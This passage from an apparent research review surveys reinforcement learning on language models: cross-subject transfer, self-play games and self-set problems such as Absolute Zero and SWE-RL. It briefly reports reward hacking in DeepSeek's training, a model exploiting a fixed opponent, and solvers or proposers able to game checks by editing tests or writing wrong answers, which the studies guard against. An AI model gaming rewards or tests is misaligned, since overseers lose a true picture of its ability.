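Training on Countdown alone gave a more extreme result. The base model went from 1% to 77% on that game, while its HumanEval score dropped from 70% to 24%. Its MATH500 score rose by 11 points, however, so the training did not produce only narrow skill. The instruction-following model lost only 3 points on HumanEval after the same training. Li and colleagues found similar problems after training the base model on code. Its answers in other subjects became too rigid in form for the grading program to extract, and its MATH500 score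 fell from 56% to 51%. The instruction-following version improved from 69% to 72% with the same training. Puzzles and mathematics helped each other. For example, training on knights and knaves raised the base model's MATH500 score to 68%.

Training on harder problems can also make a model's skills narrower. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all their mathematics problems and another mainly on the hard ones. After 200 steps, the model trained mainly on hard problems scored 5.9 points higher than the other on the AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. They suggest mixing easy and hard problems to help the gains carry over to other tasks.

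Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared transfer in both directions between four subjects, using a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The subjects were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, which means turning an English question into a database query. The study gives lower bounds on accuracy, which allow for luck in the choice of test problems and in the model's sampling. For a subject the model did not train on, the bound is

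true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 2.4 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

Nine of the twelve pairs beat the base model's accuracy even by this cautious measure. Training on mathematics improved accuracy in every other subject, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, in general knowledge. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on other subjects. After training on database queries, the bound for mathematics accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, but the bound already subtracts about 2.4 points, so the measured loss was probably nearer 1.6. Accuracy on database queries improved little after training on other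 subjects, with every bound below 13%, perhaps partly because a query counts only if the model wraps it in a special format.

In this study, training on mathematics improved programming, whereas Li and colleagues found that it made programming worse. The two studies used different models and different coding problems, and with small models the format of the answer can change a score by more than most of the reported transfer effects. Mathematics looks like a useful subject to train on, but the size of any single gain is not very informative.

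### Conversation and writing

Programs can still check answers in logic and database tasks. DeepSeek tested its model between training stages, which offers some evidence about conversation. After the model learned a conversational style from a few thousand examples, a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%. On two tests in which a judge model compares models' replies to ordinary requests, one score rose from 50% to 56% and the other fell from 77% to 73%. Its score for following instructions barely changed.

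The conversation scores rose much more when DeepSeek trained for them directly. The last stage added general requests, with rewards from models trained to predict which reply is better. The two scores rose from 62% to 88% and from 76% to 92%, while the AIME score rose by less than two points. DeepSeek had used the prompt format of one of the conversation tests to build its comparisons of replies, so the gain on that test may overstate the improvement. The company limited the general part of this stage to 400 steps because longer training seemed to lead to reward hacking.

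Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The other learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, a method called distillation. The researchers first discarded the solutions with wrong answers.

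The average mathematics score rose from 28% to 54% with reinforcement learning and to 50% with imitation. On four tests of coding, science, medicine and planning, the average rose from 30% to 51% with reinforcement learning and to 45% with imitation. (The paper gives 60% for reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51%.) The two methods differed much more on four tests that need little reasoning, which cover answering questions in a conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting false statements. Reinforcement learning raised the average on these from 46% to 53%, while imitation lowered it to 21%.

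Huan and colleagues summarise results like these in a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

On the tests that need little reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29. Almost 90% of that came from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. This is a relative gain of 182% (the increase divided by the starting score). Instruction following rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. Without the conversation test, the index would be about 5. The starting score of 10% also suggests that the base model had trouble with the form of the answers. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics did no harm in these areas, which is still a clear advantage over imitation.

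Among more than 20 publicly available models, those trained by reinforcement learning also kept their other abilities better than those trained to copy another model's text, although the models differed in many other ways. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model itself writes, which requires smaller changes. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed the model's use of connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

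None of the four tests involves writing a story or an essay, so the experiment doesn't show how mathematics training affects writing. Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as limited in writing, but they don't compare its prose with the base model's. DeepSeek improved the writing of later versions by training them on examples of writing.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

A base model may already be able to solve a problem but do so only occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested for this by allowing many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

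pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving each one, but the trained model still solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable on average but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

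Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every set of mathematics problems they tried, with models from two families. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base model's right answers to hard problems rested on correct reasoning about as often as the trained model's, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The base models would also produce the trained models' solutions fairly readily. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In their tests, distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

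DeepSeek's account of its base model partly supports this. The training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. Cheng and colleagues also describe experiments in which other researchers improved Qwen models' mathematics with random rewards, deliberately wrong rewards or a single training example. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. These methods work much less well on other families of models, which is a reason for caution about transfer studies that rely mostly on Qwen.

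Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with many attempts on their own models and found that the result depended on the task and the size of the model. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The 32-billion-parameter base model did not catch up within the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in the text that base models learn from, both trained models solved problems that their base models could not. Training also makes a model's attempts more alike, which lowers its score over many attempts (pass@k). Sampling words more randomly recovered some of the loss, so pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as the model's ability.

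Training for longer or increasing the difficulty during training may also change the results. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model developed strategies after prolonged training that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. Stojanovski and colleagues taught a model to spell words backwards, starting with three letters and adding more once it got 70% right. It learned faster than a model given words of every length from the start, and ended up better even on the longest words. Solving easier versions first can help a model learn to solve a problem that it always fails at first.

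The 2026 studies don't settle the dispute. Zhu and colleagues say that training gave their model new capabilities, because its guaranteed accuracy in each subject it trained on was 9 to 51 points above the base model's. But this is accuracy averaged over single attempts, and everyone agrees that training raises that. Another of their results is evidence against new capabilities. They compressed the effect of training into 3,984 numbers, each limited to one of five values, and kept 84% to 97% of the fully trained models' accuracy. For mathematics, the whole change fit in 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. A change this small could hardly contain much new mathematics, so it probably worked mostly by redirecting what the base model already knew.

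Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to disprove false mathematical claims. Each claim was a true theorem with one condition removed, and a program checked whether the model's example met the remaining conditions but violated the conclusion. The model's success rate on new claims rose from 30% to 50%. With eight attempts, it solved 68% of them, compared with 49% for the untrained model. That lead may not last with more attempts, because Yue and colleagues usually saw the base model catch up at far more than eight.

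The same study found that training also changed the model's ability to recognise true theorems, which the reward never measured. Every claim in the training set was false, and after training only to imitate counterexamples, the model went from recognising 27% of true theorems to 0%. Further training that rewarded the model only for refuting the conclusion raised this to 65%. Giving partial credit for each condition met led to about the same success with counterexamples, but the model recognised only 34% of true theorems. The untrained model's 27% may partly reflect how it worded its answers, because an answer counted only if it gave a definite verdict. The difference between the two rewards is stronger evidence that a small change to the reward can greatly affect a related skill, since both models had the same earlier training.

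The dispute also affects what transfer means. If training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics because the model already knew the mathematics, then the puzzles made it better at using particular knowledge from its original training text, rather than teaching it a general skill. This would explain why, in the study by Cheng and colleagues, subjects unfamiliar to the model gain so little from training on other subjects. Results on zebra puzzles suggest that reinforcement learning can also create new ability, but the model had to train on that type of puzzle.

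### Solved problems and rejected papers

The best models of 2026 are much larger than those in the transfer experiments, and their results are also uneven. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

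In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, whose authors then judged the results. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

These results do not show that training on checkable problems produces systems that are only good at checkable problems. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their agents used different models from the one that nearly completed Tier 4. The companies also don't publish the full mix of tasks they train on. Rewards for correct mathematics may have contributed a lot to Astra's success, but so may better text, a larger model or more computing time per problem. The research may have been rejected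 because the models had too little training on open-ended work, or because they have a weakness that such training would not fix. To separate these explanations, a company would have to train the same large model with and without one type of task, and publish the results.

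## Do games played between copies of a language model teach anything beyond the games?

The sceptic in the 2023 discussion predicted that a language model rewarded for winning at chess would improve at chess but not on the law exam. Researchers have since run a similar experiment with simpler games. They had a language model play against itself, rewarded it for winning, and tested it on mathematics, science and logic before and after the training.

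*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three text games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. In the trading game, two players exchange wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The players value each resource differently, so some trades benefit both, but only the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

### One model in both seats

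The same model plays both sides. On each turn it reads the state of the game and which player it is, writes out its reasoning, and puts its move in a marked place. A program extracts the move and updates the game. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote, including its reasoning, more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

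The two rewards always cancel out, so an average over both players is zero even if one seat has a large advantage, as the first player does in Tic-Tac-Toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each seat in each game:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × result

advantage = result − new average

Suppose the first player's average is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. If the first player wins, its average rises to 0.43 and its advantage is 0.57. If the second player wins, its average rises to −0.33 and its advantage is 1.33, so the second player's win counts more than twice as much. When the researchers removed these averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote almost nothing except its moves. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

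### A hand of Kuhn Poker

Kuhn Poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card, and the third card stays hidden. If one player bets another chip, the other can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the higher card wins.

Suppose the model holds the jack and its opponent bets. Folding loses the one chip the model has already put in the pot, while calling loses two, because both of the other cards beat a jack. The model should fold, and Liu and colleagues give an example in which it makes this calculation.

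The queen is harder to play, because the opponent could have the king or the jack. If p is the chance that the opponent has the jack, then

value of calling = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

value of folding = −1

Calling is better when p is more than 1/4. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fraction b of the time, it has the jack in b/(1 + b) of its bets. This is more than 1/4 when b is more than 1/3, so the model should then call with the queen. In self-play, the opponent is also learning. The model learns to call if the opponent bluffs too often and to fold if it never bluffs.

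Playing a hand like this could give a model practice in listing cases, calculating expected values, and reasoning about what another player's action reveals. Listing cases is useful in much of mathematics, and calculating expected values in some of it.

### Gains on exam questions

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, one of graduate-level science questions, and one of exam questions from many subjects. Training on three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, from 34.0% to 44.5%, and repeating the training with different random seeds gave almost the same average. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the score to 43.4%. Training the same model directly on mathematics problems raised it to 46.0%, only 1.5 points more than the three games did.

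A larger Qwen base model also gained about 10 points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained only 2.0, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4.

These gains extend well beyond the games, but some of them may have little to do with strategy. Before training, the small Qwen model won 17.5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Its games against itself averaged 1.7 moves, compared with 7.6 after 128 training steps. The untrained model was probably ending its games early by making invalid moves.

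The scores on games outside the training set support the same conclusion. A version trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, which involves no dice or deception, won 98% of its games of Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, against Gemini, while the base model won 0.2%. The same version won 80% of its games of Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other, compared with 50% for the base model. A model trained to follow instructions, but without this training on games, won 98% and 76% of the same two games. Learning to follow rules and answer in the required form would explain most of these improvements, and it would also raise exam scores.

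To show that the model had learned to reason, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, which the researchers treat as nearly perfect transfer. But listing cases is a standard way to solve mathematics problems, so a model could do it equally often in both places without having learned it from poker.

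### Does winning require good reasoning?

The comparison with fixed opponents is more informative. Liu and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on Kuhn Poker against two language models that did not change during training. Its benchmark average fell from 34.0% before training to 29.6% against Mistral-Small-3 and 33.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Self-play raised it to 43.4%.

The model trained against Gemini won none of its games early on, but 62.5% of them by step 384. The model trained by self-play had a win rate that stayed between 50% and 53% against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so its matches were always close. Liu and colleagues conclude that an improving opponent forces a model to reason, while a fixed one lets it find and exploit a weakness. The model that learned to beat Gemini only partly fits the sceptic's prediction. It scored higher than the untrained model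 on four of the eight benchmarks, gaining 8 points on the exam questions from many subjects, but lower on the other four, losing 13 points on one school mathematics competition.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem with rewarding results. One player might fold a jack because opponents who bet usually have good cards. Another might list the possible outcomes and compare their expected values. Both earn the same reward, but only the second player's reasoning would help with a mathematics problem.

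Their solution is to have GPT-4 read a sample of the games and give each one two marks. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract, structured and principled the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent as the game goes on. Training then uses

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win with a game advantage of 0.6 counts as 0 if both marks are 0, and as 0.8 if both are 1. Oddly, a loss counts fully against abstract reasoning but not at all against reasoning with a φ of 0. Apart from the small ψ bonus, the formula therefore favours abstract reasoning only if that reasoning wins more often than expected.

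Feng and colleagues used the same three games and the same Qwen model, and report that its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 20%, or from three of the 30 problems to six. On AMC-23, another school competition, the score rose from 50% to 60%. They also ran SPIRAL's published code, and the resulting model scored 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42% to 62% on the same test.

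The test has only 40 problems, so the difference between 45% and 50% is two problems, which is too few to show clearly that SPIRAL failed to replicate. Liu and colleagues also averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which makes their score less noisy. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on gains measured on any one small competition.

Five human raters found the reasoning of Feng and colleagues' model more abstract and better developed than the other models'. This confirms that training produced the style GPT-4 rewarded, but a model could learn to sound abstract without reasoning any better. The method also loses part of the appeal of training on games, because the reward again depends on a judge's opinion.

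### Games written by a model

A model may also stop learning from three small games. Two good players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, and a draw gives both a reward of zero. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces new games automatically, and the paper uses these games for both distillation and self-play.

GPT-5 writes the rules of a new game in English, then writes code for it inside one of three templates. The templates cover placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading resources, and each is based on one of SPIRAL's three games. The template's code deals the cards, hides each player's private information, reads the moves and assigns the rewards, and GPT-5 can't change any of it. In a betting game, for example, GPT-5 can decide only how to rank the hands and explain the ranking to the players. A mistake in GPT-5's code can still make the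 wrong player win, but it can't make both players win.

The new games often have unusual rules. In one grid game, both players place the same mark, and whoever completes a line loses. In one card game, the hand with the higher sum wins, but the sum wraps around to zero at a set number, as hours do on a clock. In one trading game, each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the last.

The system then tests each game by running two copies with the same random seed and the same moves. Renaming the pieces must not change the result, and changing the opponent's hidden cards must not change what a player can see. These tests don't check whether the code matches the English rules. So a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the rules without seeing GPT-5's code, and the system plays both versions 60 times with the same moves. If any result differs, the system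 rejects the game.

Li and colleagues checked the tests on 30 deliberately broken versions of SPIRAL's three games, and the tests caught all of them. When a broken version counted the loser as the winner, only the comparison with a second version caught the fault, because every game still ended properly with one winner and one loser. Two models could still misread the rules in the same way, so the researchers also checked ten accepted games by hand. Eight matched their rules exactly. One had an extra rule for a situation the original rules did not cover, and one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

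GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 26 entered the collection. Adding SPIRAL's three games made 29 families, each a game and its variants. The 336 variants change the rules, the size of the board or deck, or only the symbols and words that describe the game.

### From a teacher's games to self-play

Training has two stages. In the first, distillation, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from the results.

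With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's separate running averages have little data behind them. Li and colleagues instead combine two estimates of how well a seat should do. One is the average result of the other games in the current batch that used the same variant and seat. The other is a prediction from the variant's rules and size, based on results across the whole collection. If there are n other games in the batch,

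expected result = (n × their average + 4 × prediction) / (n + 4)

The program plays each selected variant five times, so n is usually 4 and the two estimates have equal weight. If the other four games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3. To calculate a move's advantage, the program subtracts the expected result from the game's actual result, then subtracts half of an estimate of how good the player's position was before the move. If that estimate is 0.4, a win gives the move an advantage of 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. A move gets less credit for a win if the position was already strong. In a test on a fixed model, the combined estimate of the expected result had less than half the squared error of the batch average alone.

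Li and colleagues tested four models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic, and tracking objects and positions. They also trained versions on other material from the same teacher. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before training (%) | Moves without reasoning (%) | Ordinary reasoning problems (%) | SPIRAL's three games (%) | GameSmith games (%) | GameSmith games, then self-play (%) |
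|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 19.4 points, but 17.0 of those came from imitating the larger model (distillation). Self-play added the other 2.4, and its gains across the four models ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. The self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, while the distillation scores come from the end of training. Choosing among several noisy scores tends to raise the result. The gain on Qwen3-4B-Base looks real, since the model stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested, but the 0.3 points on GLM-4-9B could easily be luck. When the researchers used SPIRAL's running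 averages for self-play on the new games, Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B ended up slightly worse than before.

SPIRAL's model gained 10.5 points on a different set of benchmarks through self-play alone. Self-play probably teaches some of what a model learns from a teacher model, such as the habit of working through a problem before answering, so it adds less after distillation.

### How much is due to the games?

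A model that imitates a teacher's games could improve simply by learning to put its answer in the expected place. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting the teacher's reasoning from the training examples and keeping only its moves, still in the required format. After training on these examples, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. It had learned to answer immediately, doing so in 99.9% of its attempts, up from 1% before training. The larger models often formatted their answers as game moves, even for questions unrelated to games.

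The gain therefore requires the teacher's reasoning. But this control doesn't measure how much the right format helps a model that still reasons, because its training taught the format and removed the reasoning at the same time. Some of the base model's errors may have been correct answers in the wrong format.

For comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base also imitated the same amount of text from the same teacher solving ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. Its score rose 15.3 points to 60.8%, compared with a gain of 17.0 points from the games. Most of the improvement would have come from imitating the teacher's reasoning on almost any suitable problem.

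In mathematics, however, the model that imitated games scored higher than the model that imitated ordinary problems, 45.7% to 40.6%. This is surprising because 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics, while the games included no mathematics problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the new card and trading games gave the model practice in arithmetic, because players have to add up hands and inventories. SPIRAL's three games require less arithmetic and led to a mathematics score of 39.6%.

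Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher after training on ordinary problems than after training on the new games, and SPIRAL's games left its average slightly lower than before training. The new games also reduced its score on graduate-level science questions from 32% to 20%. Li and colleagues describe Mistral-Nemo as the weakest of the four models. If games mainly help a model use abilities it acquired from text, a weaker model would have fewer abilities to use. This would fit the earlier finding that training on other subjects helps a model less in a subject it doesn't know well, though results from one model are weak evidence.

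Variety seems to matter more than quantity. With the same number of recorded games, going from 4 game families to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. The largest increase came between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, adding more than about 1,000 recorded games made almost no difference. Both experiments used distillation, so they don't show that more families improve self-play. But variety did help keep self-play from running out of useful games. By the end of training on SPIRAL's three games, 25% to 31% of games were draws, compared with 5% to 14% on the new games with Li and colleagues' method.

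The gains were also largest in the skills the games use most. Distillation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 28.5 points in logic, 18.9 in keeping track of objects and positions, 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge, and self-play then helped most in logic.

The LSAT, the law exam in the sceptic's example, still had a section of puzzles in 2023 about ordering or grouping things from a list of clues. One of the 13 benchmarks asks a model to put five objects in order from clues. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on it rose from 38% to 83% after distillation from the new games, and to 84% with ordinary reasoning problems instead. Training on games could therefore improve a model's score on part of the LSAT, but ordinary reasoning problems could improve it about as much.

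None of these studies trained a model on chess, and none produced a very strong player. Before self-play, the Qwen3-4B model won 39.7% of its best-of-three series against an instruction-following model of the same size on game variants not used in training, and it won 42.5% afterwards. Training a language model to superhuman strength at a single game could still give it narrower skills or damage its other skills.

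### Arcade games and word games

Games can also improve a model without self-play. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text. In Snake, the model saw a position from a two-snake game and had to name the best and worst moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned 90 or 180 degrees. A program rewarded correct answers and added a small bonus for the right format.

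Xie and colleagues report that the Qwen model improved on mathematics questions with diagrams and on questions from many academic subjects. Its average gain on three mathematics benchmarks was larger than that of a model trained on mathematics. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. The Qwen model already followed instructions before this training, so its gains are less likely to come from better formatting than those of SPIRAL's base models.

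The training contained no worked mathematics problems, but the prompts included hints, written by GPT-4o, that involved some mathematics. One hint was to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, which gives a model that follows it practice in arithmetic with coordinates. Xie and colleagues found that such hints improved the model's later performance on mathematics questions, so the gain did not come from the rules of Snake alone.

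The model also played seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its combined score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pacman, where scores are much higher than in most of the others. It improved in five games, did as badly as before in Pong, and fell from 9 points to 0 in Breakout.

Most of these games require little language, but an earlier self-play system called SPAG used a word game, Adversarial Taboo. One player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it without realising, while the other tries to guess the word first. Li and colleagues cite SPAG among the systems whose training on games improved reasoning, though Liu and colleagues point out that it used only this game and learned from batches of games collected beforehand. A program can decide the winner by checking what the players said. But the score doesn't depend on how good the conversation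 is, so a dull question that gets the other player to say the word scores as much as a clever story that does the same.

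## Can a model keep setting itself useful problems?

The sceptic in the 2023 discussion also thought that self-play would not work for a task like "solve this math problem". A math problem doesn't get harder when a model learns to solve it, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Researchers have since had one copy of the model, the proposer, write problems for another copy, the solver. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver finds difficult but not impossible, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves.

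A newly invented problem has no answer key, so the system needs a way to find the right answer. The proposer also has to keep finding problems that teach the solver something.

### Programs as problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the programming language Python to supply the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, if the program adds up the even numbers in a list and the input is the list 3, 4, 10, the output is 14.

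The system makes a problem by hiding the result, the list or the program. The solver may see the program and the list and have to predict the result, 14. It may see the program and the 14 and have to find any list that produces it. Or it may see several lists with their results and a short description, and have to write the program, which Python then tests on lists the solver has not seen.

Before the solver sees a problem, Python checks that the program runs without errors and doesn't use certain packages that could damage the computer. It also runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program that picks a random number has no single right answer.

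The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, 0.25 if it succeeds in six, and zero if it succeeds in none or all eight. The training program also shows the proposer some earlier problems and prompts it to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

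They trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, an ordinary base model and a version specialised in code. The ordinary model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, and the coding model's rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Their averages on three coding tests rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. Larger coding models gained more in mathematics, with improvements of 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

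Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with those of six models that other groups had trained on existing coding problems, which improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. That average exaggerates the contrast, because four of the six started from an instruction-following version of Qwen that already scored 37.0% in mathematics, close to where the Absolute Zero models finished. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained 15.2, so the model still seems to have learned more from self-set problems than from existing ones.

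Two other groups had trained the ordinary base model directly on mathematics problems, and their versions scored 38.5% and 41.6%. Absolute Zero came close to these scores without using any outside mathematics problems. But Qwen models often improve easily, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved only from 3.4% to 6.8% in mathematics after Absolute Zero training.

### Faults in real software

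A model that writes its own small programs can explore everything that follows from the rules of Python, but it can't learn from those programs how people organise a large software project. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a model real projects to damage and repair. This is close to a task on the 2023 list, fixing a bug without breaking anything else.

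The proposer receives a project with no instructions for running its tests and has to work out how to run them. It then damages the code and weakens or deletes the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver, which is the same model with different instructions, sees the damaged project and the changes that would restore the tests. It has to repair the code until all the relevant tests pass. Before scoring, a program puts the original test files back so that the solver can't succeed by editing them. The system also deletes the project's recorded history, because the solver could copy the undamaged code from it.

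The system accepts a fault only if the tests pass on the original project, enough of them fail after the damage, and the weakened tests hide some of the failures. It also restores each damaged file on its own, and rejects the whole problem if restoring any one of them doesn't make at least one failing test pass, because that file didn't contribute to the fault. When the solver fails to repair a fault, its attempt can become a new problem, with the solver's mistakes added to the original damage.

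The model was a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet had reinforcement learning. It improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks describe problems in English, but the self-play training specified them only through tests. The skill therefore carried over to problems stated in a different way, although they still involved repairing software.

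The proposer needed help to find good problems. When the researchers only asked it to introduce a bug, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from these. The solver learned more when they told the proposer to remove large pieces of code, and most when they had it remove code in some cases and undo a past change to the project in others. Rewarding the proposer for problems of the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it only for passing the checks. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug instructive. Much of the value came from the programmers who wrote the projects and the researchers who wrote the instructions.

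A model trained only to repair stored faults from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept making new faults. A model trained only to create faults got worse at repairing them.

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to questions that require searching for information. The proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver first tries to answer using the documents that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones. If it can't, the system discards the question. If it can, the solver then has to find the answer by searching for itself. Without the first test, the proposer could win every time by writing questions whose supposed answers were wrong.

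### When the model marks its own answers

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside source of answers. Its proposer writes mathematics questions in words, and the solver answers each one several times. The most common answer then serves as the right one, and the solver earns 1 whenever it gives that answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, state the proposer's reward for difficulty as

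reward = the smaller of s and 1 − s

where s is the share of answers in the largest group. If five of ten answers agree, the proposer earns 0.5, the maximum. If all ten agree, it earns nothing. The system subtracts a penalty for questions with wording similar to others in the same batch.

Training a model on problems it sets itself works surprisingly well over a short run. Li and colleagues compared several methods on a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests before training. Absolute Zero raised the average to 46.4% and R-Zero raised it to 49.1%. R-Zero has the advantage of practising on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero practises on programs. R-Zero also uses the model's most common answer to each question as the correct one, and that answer is right more often than a typical single attempt.

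Performance declines in longer runs. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the same base model for 15 rounds and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a strict rule for matching answers. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4.

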